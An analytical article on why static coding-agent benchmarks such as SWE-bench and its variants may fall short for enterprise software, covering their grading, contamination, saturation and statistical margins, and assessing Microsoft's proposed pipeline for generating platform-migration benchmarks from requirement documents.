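# Why static coding-agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench fall short when enterprise requirements keep changing

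## How a fixed coding benchmark works and what changes in company software

A coding agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands on its own. A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with automatic grading, which researchers and companies use to compare agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known one, SWE-bench, from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. It is a static, or fixed, benchmark, meaning that its makers settled the tasks, software environments and tests at release.

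Company software keeps changing, and Saxena, Maurya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* that people must revise a static benchmark by hand when requirements change. They say this makes it difficult to compare agents over time and creates recurring maintenance work.

How far that is right depends in part on what exactly a benchmark holds still, which is easiest to see in a single task.

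### One task from issue to score

Scikit-learn is a widely used Python library for machine learning. Its code and the record of every change to it are stored in a repository on the website GitHub. A user reported there that one of the library's statistical models, HuberRegressor, crashed when given true/false values. The user expected the library to convert those values to numbers, as it already did for a related model. A developer submitted a fix and a new test as a pull request, a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review, and the maintainers accepted it.

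Jimenez and colleagues turned this episode into a task instance, which is one item of the benchmark. It consists of a snapshot, a written request and some tests. The snapshot is the state of the repository at the commit on which the developer based the fix. The request is the text of the user's report, along with any comments posted before the developer's first commit. The benchmark excludes later comments because they might reveal the solution. The tests come from the pull request. One is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the snapshot and passes once the developer's fix is applied. Nine others are pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix. They are there to catch regressions, where a change breaks behaviour that worked before. The developer's own fix is called the reference patch, or the gold patch in some sources. A patch is a file that lists which lines to remove and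 which to add.

The agent gets the snapshot and the request, but never the tests, and it does not have to reproduce the reference patch. In the 2023 experiments, the model received the request with a selection of files and wrote a patch in one go. Today a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a working environment, usually lets it search the repository and run code before it submits a patch.

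For the scikit-learn task, Claude 2 wrote a small new function that converts true/false values to numbers. The human developer did this more neatly by passing an extra argument to a checking function already in the library. Both versions pass the tests, so the task counts as solved.

The grading itself is mechanical. A program resets the repository to the recorded commit, switches on the environment for that release of the project, installs the code, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. If the patch does not apply, even after an automatic attempt to tidy it up, the task scores zero. A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure. The task is resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes, and the benchmark score is a plain percentage:

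score = 100 × (tasks in which all of these tests pass) ÷ (all tasks)

A patch receives no partial credit. In another task, a user of the astronomy library Astropy asked for its reader of QDP data files to accept commands in lower case as well as in capitals. Claude 2 changed the pattern that matched the commands from capitals to lower case, and both the new test and some existing tests failed. The reference patch made the program ignore case. Of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that Jimenez and colleagues sorted by outcome, 110 resolved their task. Another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something else, so they received no credit. The tests are strict about breakage but often cover the request itself thinly, since the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and only one fail-to-pass test.

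### The SWE-bench family

To build the original set, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix and dropped every candidate that would not install or had no test that failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of them.

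Several hand-revised variants followed, that is, new versions made by people who select, correct or extend the tasks.

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Languages | Why its makers built it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | Python | Earlier benchmarks mostly held short, self-contained problems |
| Lite | March 2024 | 300 | Python | Cheaper and faster runs |
| Verified | August 2024 | 500 | Python | To screen out unclear requests and unfair tests |
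| Multi-SWE-bench | 2025 | 1,632 | Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C, C++ | To test agents outside Python |
| Multilingual | 2025 | 300 | Nine languages | To test agents outside Python |
| Pro | September 2025 | 1,865 | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go | Leaked solutions, trivial tasks and high scores on Verified |

SWE-bench Lite exists to save money, and the SWE-bench notes describe its tasks as simpler and each confined to one file. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that Verified was made to fix the original set, in which some tasks were hard or impossible to solve as written. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) points out that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro's own reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and 276 of its tasks come from the private code of startups.

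The makers of these benchmarks did not revise any task because its requirement had changed. Yet Saxena and colleagues cite Lite and Verified as examples of the variants that result when requirements change and people must revise a benchmark by hand. The family shows that people do revise benchmarks by hand and that this takes work, but it is weak evidence that changing requirements are the reason. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, similarly describes the later benchmarks as refining data quality, widening the scope or testing something new.

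### What stays frozen, and what a company changes

A benchmark of this type holds four things constant, but a company can change any one of them without changing the others.

The set of tasks is the most visible fixed part. Jimenez and colleagues called their benchmark "continually updatable" because the same procedure could turn newer pull requests into new tasks. But the SWE-bench website still lists 2,294 tasks for the original, and *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) treats a benchmark as static if it stays unchanged after release. Other groups now run live benchmarks, which regularly add newly created tasks, usually through an automated pipeline.

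The requirement inside each task is also fixed. The request includes only what was written before the developer began to commit the fix, and nobody can add a later comment saying that the users have changed their minds. SWE-bench Pro goes further than the original by adding a list of requirements to each request and, where it matters, the exact names of the functions that the tests will call. This makes the grading fairer, but it also ties each task more closely to decisions made at one point in time.

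The third is the software environment. For every release of every project, Jimenez and colleagues set up an environment with suitable versions of Python and the libraries the project needs. They also copied the repositories so later edits to a project's history could not make a task unusable. SWE-bench Pro supplies its environments as Docker images, which are ready-made packages that run the same way on any machine.

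The last part of a task is its grading tests, with a stored list of which ones must pass. A task from the original SWE-bench, which OpenAI reproduces for a different purpose, shows how quickly such a list can become outdated. In that task, a scikit-learn argument called "copy" had no effect, and the hidden test passes only if the code warns that the argument is deprecated and that support for it will end in version 0.24. The warning was right for the release in question but becomes outdated at version 0.24, and the test will still require it whenever anyone runs the task.

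A live benchmark updates only the set of tasks. Each new task's request, environment and tests stay fixed from the day it is collected.

In a company the same four things change, often for unrelated reasons. People add, revise and withdraw requirements while the software is in use. If the tax office requires a new number on every invoice, the frozen set has no task for it. If the company drops a feature, an agent that removes it correctly will fail the old pass-to-pass tests for that feature. When a company replaces a platform, as Microsoft did in the migration that Saxena and colleagues describe, the benchmark's environment is no longer the one where the code has to run. A deprecated library, which its maintainers plan to withdraw, causes a problem that is harder to notice, because code that calls it still works in a frozen environment with the old version installed.

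Policy changes are perhaps the most awkward kind, because a new rule, such as a ban on customer data in log files, applies to every task at once but does not appear in any of the requests. Saxena and colleagues say that platforms, operational policies and troubleshooting guides may change frequently, but they do not measure how often.

### A refund window and two kinds of validity

In this invented example, an online shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase. In January someone reports that the refund page accepts requests of any age, and asks that it refuse those made after day 30. A developer fixes the page and adds three tests, for requests on day 10, day 20 and day 31. The shop saves the report, the fix and the tests as a task for comparing coding agents. In June the shop shortens the refund window to 14 days.

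| Request made on | January test expects | Code with the 30-day rule | Code with the 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Accept | Accepts | Accepts |
| Day 20 | Accept | Accepts | Refuses |
| Day 31 | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |

Suppose the shop runs the January tests on code that an agent wrote in June. The correct code, with the 14-day rule, fails the day-20 test and gets no credit, while the outdated code passes every test. Only the day-20 test distinguishes the two versions. Without that test, both would pass, and nobody looking at the results would notice that the rule had changed.

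The January task remains valid after the requirement changes. If an agent gets the January snapshot and the January request, the right answer is still the 30-day rule, and the tests still grade it correctly. The benchmark therefore has internal validity, meaning that it grades its own tasks correctly. Requirement change first threatens external validity, which is whether a score predicts performance on other work, such as the company's current tasks. It affects internal validity only when somebody mixes versions from different dates, for instance by updating the request to 14 days but not the tests.

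The January score doesn't automatically become a poor guide when the rule changes, since an agent that can write a 30-day rule can presumably write a 14-day rule. It does become one if the June work is different in kind, and it may well be. In June, someone has to find every place where the shop's code assumes 30 days, including the confirmation emails and the old tests, and decide what happens to customers who bought in May. The January task includes none of this work. Whether such differences are large enough to change which agent the shop should choose is an empirical question that the example can't settle. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the company's announcement of its own benchmark, advises engineering leaders that the only true measure of an agent's usefulness is how well it performs on their internal repositories.

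Editing the task also makes it harder to compare agents over time. If the shop leaves the task alone, it can compare January's agent with June's, but only on a rule it has abandoned. If it edits the task, the January score belongs to a different test, and the shop has to run January's agent again on the new version, provided the old model is still available. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that fixed benchmarks are useful for reproducibility and transparent evaluation.

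Benchmarks also have flaws unrelated to changing requirements. Internal validity usually fails because of problems present at release, such as a test that requires a function name not given in the request. External validity can also be poor from the start. According to the SWE-bench post on Multilingual, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63% of Verified and 43% of the tasks in other languages. The gap may reflect harder tasks as well as unfamiliar languages.

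One problem that comes with age is contamination, which is a model's exposure in training to the benchmark's tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to letting students see the questions and answers before an exam. Contamination raises a model's score without necessarily improving its ability to do other work. The risk was clear early on because public GitHub code is a common source of training data, and OpenAI warned of it when it released SWE-bench Verified.

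A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are too close to the attainable maximum to distinguish between models. That maximum can be well below 100% if some tasks are impossible as written. On Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI asked whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures. Pro was meant to restore some headroom. In the 2025 paper by Deng and colleagues, no model reached 45% on Pro's public tasks, but Jiang and colleagues report 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 in a 2026 update of their survey. The two figures may come from different harnesses, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but much of the headroom is gone.

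Contamination and saturation would make a benchmark less useful over time even for a company whose rules never changed. OpenAI cited contamination and faulty tests when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in 2026, so its decision is not evidence that changing requirements made the benchmark obsolete.

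## What fixed benchmarks measure well

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, it said the benchmark had given a strong signal of progress after its release. That signal depended on the tasks staying the same.

### Same tasks, same tests

A fixed benchmark lets a team check whether a new model has improved its coding agent, because the old and new versions get the same requests in the same environments. A program runs the tests, so the team doesn't have to debate which answer looks better. Watching developers use the new version for a month is a less controlled comparison, since their work will differ from the month before. In BLOG@CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, the Google engineer Satish Chandra grants that real users' experience is the ultimate measure. But it arrives late and inconveniences some of those users, so most companies also keep a set of tasks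 to run offline.

Outsiders can also repeat the measurement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group reruns the benchmark. The group uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. It also numbers each version of its setup and keeps a public log of changes. In February 2026, the group upgraded its harness, environments and limits on how much text a model may process, then reran key models. Scores rose significantly, and because the models and tasks were the same, the improvement came from the setup.

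The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, measured the effect of the harness more directly. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of Pro's public tasks with Terminus-2, a plain harness that offers only a command line, and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7% with Terminus-2, more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. Opus 4.6 therefore leads GPT-5.4 by about six points with Terminus-2 but trails it by about four in the makers' figures. CAIS could not have isolated the harness's effect if the tasks had changed between runs.

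To credit a higher score to the model, an evaluator therefore has to keep the harness, prompt and spending limits constant as well as the tasks. The testing company Vals AI comes close on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, where 84 of the 88 entries use the same minimal harness.

### What a Verified task demands

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined the benchmark's tasks for Epoch AI. The tasks come from 12 Python projects, but nearly half are from the web framework Django, and over 80% are from the five largest projects. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9%, and refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 4%.

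Most of the tasks are small. The people who screened them for OpenAI estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. The table combines those estimates with Brand and Denain's figures for the average size of the reference patch and Vals AI's results for an older and a newer model.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved | Claude Opus 5 solved |
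|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 5 | 73% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 14 | 48% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 | 14% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | – | 0% | 100% |

The time estimates are probably too low. Brand and Denain mention a check by the evaluation group METR, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the tasks in the shortest band. The sample is tiny, and the engineers may not have known the code. The bands work much better as a ranking of difficulty, at least for the older model, whose success rate falls steadily as the bands get longer.

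In a typical task, an agent has to use a bug report to find the fault in a large codebase, search the files with ordinary tools, and change one or two functions without breaking anything else. It seldom has to decide what the user wants, because the screeners removed unclear requests. The rule that each pull request must change the project's tests also favours small, isolated bugs. The projects are well known, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

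SWE-bench Verified measures the ability to find and fix a small, described fault in a known Python project. This is narrower than software engineering, but companies pay people to do it. In June 2025, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of the benchmark would be strong evidence that models could fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own.

### Scores near the ceiling

Verified has since become saturated. The table gives recent scores for some leading models. Vals AI ran the Verified tests itself and last updated them on September 1, 2026. The Pro figures come from the models' makers, who each choose their own harness.

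| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 58.6% |

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A June 2026 table by the trade publication R&D World (2026) gives the same 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 89.9%, dated September 22, 2026, was still the highest maker-reported score on the benchmark in early November.

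Some of that rise did not come from better models. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score in the first runs, and the same model now scores 41.8% on the leaderboard of Deng and colleagues. According to the leaderboard's notes, some runs had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while others had no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. Up to 18 of the 57 points may therefore reflect a more generous setup.

Near the top of the scale, small gaps become hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% on Verified equals 485 of 500 tasks, and Claude Fable 5's 95.0% equals 475. We can estimate how reliable this ten-task lead is by treating the 500 tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. Deng and colleagues also use binomial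 proportions to calculate the margins of error on their leaderboard.

- Opus 5: √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 500) = 0.00763, which gives 97.0% ± 1.5 points
- Fable 5: √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) = 0.00975, which gives 95.0% ± 1.9 points
- The gap: √(0.00763² + 0.00975²) = 0.0124, which gives 2.0 ± 2.4 points

The interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points. It includes zero, so based on these totals the two models could be equally good.

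That calculation overstates the uncertainty because it treats the models as if they had worked on different tasks. A fixed benchmark gives both models the same tasks, so they can be compared using only the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. Let b be the number of tasks that only Opus 5 solved, c the number that only Fable 5 solved, and n the total number of tasks. The margin of error on the gap is then 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n. With b = 10 and c = 0, the margin is 1.2 points and the interval excludes zero. With b = 20 and c = 10, it is 2.1 points and the interval includes zero. Vals AI's results by difficulty rule out the first case, since Fable 5 solved one more task than Opus 5 in the band from one to four hours. Determining whether Opus 5's lead is statistically significant would require task-by-task results.

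Even a firm lead on Verified may be a poor guide to the gap between the same models on other benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.2 points ahead of Fable 5 on Verified but 15.4 points behind it on Pro, although the makers used different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Brand and Denain also estimated that 5 to 10% of Verified's tasks were flawed, which leaves a better model even less room to score higher. Vals AI has stopped running Verified on new models because of saturation.

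### Whether the order holds on other tasks

A company choosing between agents can tolerate inflated scores as long as the better agent still scores higher. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) provides an early test of this, using 1,319 tasks from issues posted between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 Python repositories. The best combination tested was the OpenHands harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken. With identical settings, it solved 43.20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the fresh tasks.

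Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents had overfitted to the old benchmark. As evidence, they report that the agent solved 22.96% of the fresh tasks from repositories already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other repositories. But the first group has only 216 tasks, so the margin of error on that four-point difference is about six points. The fresh tasks were also bigger, with reference patches averaging 102.6 lines (median 24), and nobody had screened the requests for clarity as OpenAI's annotators did for Verified. The agent solved 48% of the fresh tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix spanned more than a hundred lines. Much of the fall in the overall score may therefore come from a different mix of tasks. For the small repairs that dominate Verified, the old score was much less misleading than the headline comparison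 makes it seem.

OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on the fresh tasks, which Zhang and colleagues call consistent with the public rankings for Verified. Its lead was slim. The runner-up, the SWE-agent harness with GPT-4.1, solved 18.57%, and two combinations tied for first on a smaller selection of 300 tasks. Zhang and colleagues reran only the leader on Verified, so they didn't test whether the rest of the order held.

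More recent results support this. The data company Snorkel AI (2026) published results in July for refreshed tasks on its own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Opus 5, which is also first on Vals AI's list, had the highest rate of passing the behavioural tests in a single attempt, at 62.1%. Snorkel AI calls this a 40% improvement on Claude Opus 4.8, which would put the older model at about 44%. The two models are in the same order on Verified, but the gap there is 8 points instead of roughly 18.

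The private code in SWE-bench Pro is a harder test, but models rank similarly on its public and private tasks. Eleven models have scores on both in the copies of the two leaderboards checked in September 2026. The same five models fill the top five places on both, and Muse Spark 1.1 is first on each. GPT-5.4 drops from second on the public tasks to fourth on the private ones, while GPT-5.2 Codex rises from tenth to sixth. The rank correlation is about 0.74, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Some of the movement is probably noise, because the private set has only 276 tasks and the runs did not all use the same harness.

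Contamination need not change the ranking either, at least between models from one company. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz quotes a footnote in which Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds when problems that show signs of memorisation are excluded. ddxgz objects that Anthropic still published the score with those problems included, and warns against comparing it with OpenAI's.

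This evidence suggests that a fixed benchmark ranks two agents fairly reliably when their scores are far apart, but it may rank them wrongly when they are only a few points apart. The scores are poor predictors of how often either agent will succeed on other work.

### Where a fixed set remains the right instrument

The clearest use of a fixed benchmark is checking whether a new version of an agent has lost abilities. A team records which tasks the old version solved, runs the new version with the same harness, and looks at every task that only the old version solved. Comparing total scores could miss these losses, since an agent that gains twelve tasks and loses twelve others has the same score as before. Saturation is an advantage here because only tasks the old version solved can reveal a loss, so far more of the benchmark is useful if that version solved 97% of the tasks than if it solved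 20%. Contamination still matters, because a model that remembers a fix may pass a task it could no longer work out.

Agents also vary from one run to the next, so a single failure proves little. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) run each model three times on the same 21 tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and its predecessor, Fable 5, in 57. The one-run difference is well within chance and gives no sign of a broad loss of ability. All 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, down from $146 with Fable 5.

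A saturated benchmark is still worth running to compare models on price. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.6 Luna solves 93.0% of Verified at $0.04 per task, and Opus 5 solves 97.0% at $1.29. A company whose work is mostly small Python repairs might reasonably start with the cheaper model. Fixed tasks also suit experiments on the harness, because a team can change one tool or instruction and see the effect on the score.

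Chandra describes using offline test sets to make such decisions before a launch, followed by a trial with real users. Even the online shop's outdated refund task would be useful for those early decisions.

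## A case report from Microsoft: moving services to a new platform

Saxena and colleagues base their argument against static benchmarks on a real example, unlike the invented refund window. In 2025, Microsoft was moving internal services to a new infrastructure platform, the shared operating systems and deployment tools on which the services run. The company wanted AI agents to do the repetitive parts of this work. To choose between agents, it needed tasks with known answers.

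### Eleven services moved by hand

The move included a switch between Windows and Linux, which affected more than program code. File paths in scripts use backslashes on Windows and forward slashes on Linux. Some source code relied on System.Drawing.Common, a graphics library that works only on Windows, so developers had to replace it with a cross-platform library such as ImageSharp or SkiaSharp. The monitoring tool Jaeger runs as a service on Windows and in a container on Linux, so its configuration differs. The platform teams also had their own requirements, such as new Dockerfiles, which describe how to build Docker images.

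Developers had already moved 11 services by hand, which took an average of 20 to 25 weeks per service and over 350 pull requests in total, or about 32 per service. Saxena and colleagues do not say how many people worked on each service or what else they did in those weeks, so the durations don't measure how much labour a migration took.

The 11 services became the first evaluation set, a static benchmark with one very large task per service. For each task, the agent would receive the repository as it was before the migration, and the reference patch was the entire difference between that version and the migrated one.

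### Why the first set was inadequate

The reference patches included work unrelated to the migration, because developers kept adding features and fixing bugs while the services moved. For the migration, one deployment file needed new environment variables (settings a program reads from its surroundings) to specify the operating system and compiler tools, but the developers' commit also added variables that only that service needed. An agent that sensibly left those out would have seemed to miss part of the answer.

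The 11 services also didn't use every part of the new platform. Some ran in Docker containers under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, while others still used older PowerShell and shell scripts. A good score on these services might therefore be a poor guide to performance on a service with a different setup.

Microsoft also wanted to know which agents were best at which types of change, such as file paths or logging. A single commit, and sometimes a single file, could include several types. With one large patch per service, evaluators could not separate the results by type.

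None of these three problems arose because a requirement changed after the set was finished. Cleaner reference patches, divided by type of change and taken from more services, would have fixed them without continuous updates. The migration is itself a changed requirement, and a benchmark written for the old platform would have missed it. But Saxena and colleagues don't describe a benchmark that went out of date. They argue, plausibly, that an agent's performance may degrade as policies and dependencies change, but they don't measure it.

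### The trouble with mixed commits

Researchers call a commit tangled when it combines changes made for different purposes. These changes are hard to separate because unrelated edits can look connected. *Atomizer* (2026), which presents a method for separating them, gives an example of two edits that involve the same variable. One removes a qualifier from the variable's declaration to fix a compiler warning, and the other corrects a mistyped function name. A tool that groups edits by the variables they share would wrongly treat them as one change.

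Edits in different places can also depend on each other. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that replaces an entry in a list of storage systems and updates the default choice elsewhere in the code. If a tool puts these edits in separate commits, the program crashes at the version in between. The researchers ran four existing methods for splitting patches into commits on 131 patches written by an AI agent. Depending on the method, 20.6% to 37.4% of the resulting commit histories had at least one version that would not run.

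It is also hard to tell whether a tool has untangled a commit correctly. Researchers often merge several real commits and check whether the tool recovers the originals. Jiang, Kim and colleagues object that the original commits are not necessarily the only reasonable way to divide the work. The same doubt applies to a benchmark built from selected parts of commits, since any mistake in the selection carries over to the answer key.

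A migration adds another difficulty because it can span many commits. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) concluded in *OS-Bench* that they could not reliably extract migration tasks from individual commits. A commit might omit part of the migration or include unrelated work, and sorting this out by hand would take substantial effort.

### From documents to reference edits

Saxena and colleagues propose to let written requirements determine which edits belong in the benchmark. Their pipeline works as follows:

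1. Developers divide the migration into narrow sub-tasks, such as updating the logging library, and write a short document about each. Saxena and colleagues call these documents Knowledge Bases. Some of them list keywords that appear in the relevant code.
2. The pipeline takes a few services that developers have already migrated and divides their changes into hunks, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
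3. It searches the hunks for each document's keywords. If a document only has a description, such as "Windows drive names", a language model writes a search pattern that finds text like C:\ or D:\.
4. The hunks that match a document become the reference edits for that sub-task, and the pipeline ignores those that match no document.

For each service *s* and sub-task *t*, the output is a triple (*a*ₛ, *t*, *H*ₛ,ₜ), where *a*ₛ is the service before migration and *H*ₛ,ₜ is the set of matching hunks. Evaluators can then see separate results for sub-tasks such as file paths and logging.

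The method removes unrelated work only if it is in a different hunk. In the deployment file described above, the necessary variables and the service-specific ones may well have been on neighbouring lines, in which case a keyword search would select both. The benchmark also covers only the parts of the platform that the migrated services use, although it grows as developers migrate more services.

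When a requirement changes, a developer edits the document or adds a new one, and the pipeline selects the hunks again. Suppose the platform team replaces its recommended logging library. Someone puts the new library's name in the logging document, and the pipeline searches for that name. But it will find nothing until a developer has moved at least one service to the new library, so the benchmark can't test agents on a requirement that nobody has implemented. Saxena and colleagues don't report trying such an update.

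They expect the documents to add little work because teams already write migration manuals and troubleshooting guides. That may be true at Microsoft, but some of the maintenance has moved from the tasks to the documents, and they give no figures for the time spent writing the documents or keeping them up to date.

### Scoring by similarity to past edits

The proposed metrics compare an agent's edits with the reference edits. A line edit counts as correct if it is within a fixed edit distance of a reference edit. Edit distance is usually the number of characters you must add, delete or replace to turn one piece of text into another. Saxena and colleagues don't say what the fixed distance is.

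- Line-edit precision is the share of the agent's edits that match a reference edit.
- Line-edit recall is the share of the reference edits that the agent matched.
- Per-document precision is the share of the documents covered by the agent that are relevant to the service. An agent covers a document if at least one of its edits matches a reference edit for that document.
- Per-document recall is the share of the required documents that the agent covered.

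Here is an invented example with three documents, all of them relevant to the service:

| Document | Reference edits | Agent's edits | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| File paths | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Logging library | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Image library | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Line-edit precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 75%, and line-edit recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. The agent covered two of the three documents, so per-document recall is 67%. The logging document counts as covered even though the agent made only one of its three edits. Per-document precision is 2 ÷ 2 = 100%, and under this definition it seems unable to fall lower. A document irrelevant to the service has no reference edits, so an agent can't cover it, however many needless changes it makes.

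Suppose the agent's two edits for the image library are correct, but it chose SkiaSharp where the developers had used ImageSharp. Saxena and colleagues list both as suitable replacements, yet the agent may get no credit because its text differs from what the developers wrote. Conversely, a file path with one wrong letter might count as a match because it is very close to the reference edit, even though the service could fail to start.

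SWE-bench avoids this problem by running tests, which is why Claude 2 got credit for its own fix to the scikit-learn bug. But tests help less when much of a migration's work is in deployment and configuration files, which a project's tests may not check. Comparing edits is a way to grade those files as well.

Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, counted a migration project as a success if AI cut the total time by at least half, including the time needed to find the relevant code, review the changes and release them. In one project, engineers converted ID numbers from 32 to 64 bits before the company ran out of them. They usually had to undo some of the model's changes, but they estimated that the migration took half as long as a similar one without AI. Developers also said that an imperfect draft was valuable because it showed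 them where to make changes. A metric based on similarity would reflect the wrong edits but not that benefit. However, the time saving is the engineers' own estimate, and an evaluator can't repeat it for every new model.

### The trial on four repositories

Saxena and colleagues tested the pipeline with 137 documents and four services. For comparison, developers built benchmarks by hand from the same services' migration commits. Precision here is the share of the pipeline's selections that also appear in the hand-made set, and recall is the share of the hand-made set that the pipeline found.

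| Repository | Precision | Recall | Missing from the pipeline's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 75% |

The precision is excellent, since everything the pipeline selected was also in the hand-made set. Saxena and colleagues call the recall "strong", which is hard to accept because it averages 0.45 across the four repositories. The pipeline missed more than half of the hand-made set on average, and three quarters of it in the fourth repository. The numbers of items may also be very small, since the four recall values equal 1/2, 2/5, 2/3 and 1/4. Saxena and colleagues do not say how many items they compared or whether these were lines, hunks or documents.

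Low recall can distort a comparison between agents. Suppose a migration needs eight edits and the benchmark contains only four of them. An agent that makes all eight correctly gets a line-edit precision of 50%, because four of its edits match nothing in the benchmark. An agent that makes only the four recorded edits scores better, with 100% precision and recall, even though it did half the job.

Keyword searches may explain some of the gaps. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to convert one type of ID by hand, which took about two years. Developers searched the code for the ID's name, which could find unrelated IDs with similar names and miss lines that supplied the ID's value without naming it. Microsoft's pipeline could likewise miss a necessary edit that contained none of the expected words.

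Saxena and colleagues offer a different explanation. They report low recall against the first version of the hand-made set, which they found included obsolete files still in the repositories. The pipeline left these files out because it takes its answers from the reference commits. That is an advantage over the hand-made set, although the pipeline would also leave out any file that developers forgot to migrate.

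It is unclear which version of the hand-made set the published figures use. If they use the first version, some of the apparent gaps are errors in the hand-made set, and the pipeline's true recall is higher by an unknown amount. If they use a corrected version, the gaps can't be due to the obsolete files. The figures don't show strong recall in either case.

Saxena and colleagues presented the project at the LLM4Code '26 workshop, and much of their paper is a proposal. The trial covers four repositories at one company and tests only the pipeline, and the paper reports no agent scores on the new benchmark. It also doesn't compare agents' SWE-bench scores with their performance on the migration, so it can't show that SWE-bench would have led Microsoft to choose the wrong agent. The authors describe how to check the accuracy of generated benchmarks as an open question.

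### Later work and other companies

Yu Kang, one of Saxena's co-authors at Microsoft, also worked on OS-Bench, which tests agents on moving code between Windows and Linux. It uses open-source projects and does not build on the document pipeline. Jin and colleagues ran each project's tests on both systems and recorded which lines of code ran on only one of them. A language model and human reviewers checked that those lines were specific to one system. The researchers then removed them, and the agent had to restore the missing support. A task counted as solved only if the tests passed on both systems. This design avoids the problem of mixed commits and accepts any working solution, but restoring deleted code is a somewhat artificial version of a migration.

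OS-Bench has 140 tasks from 111 repositories. The best results were 26.4% for moves to Linux, by Claude Opus 4.8, and 20.4% for moves to Windows, by GPT-5.6 Sol. In Vals AI's runs, the same models solved 88.6% and 96.2% of SWE-bench Verified. OS-Bench's tasks are much larger, averaging 271 platform-specific lines across seven files, and Jin and colleagues limited each run to 100 steps and set the models' reasoning to medium. Even so, the gap is good evidence that a high score on Verified doesn't mean an agent can handle a platform migration. It is weaker evidence against static benchmarks in general, because OS-Bench is also static.

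With the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the Linux tests on 50 of 91 tasks, but only 22 of those 50 solutions also passed on Windows.

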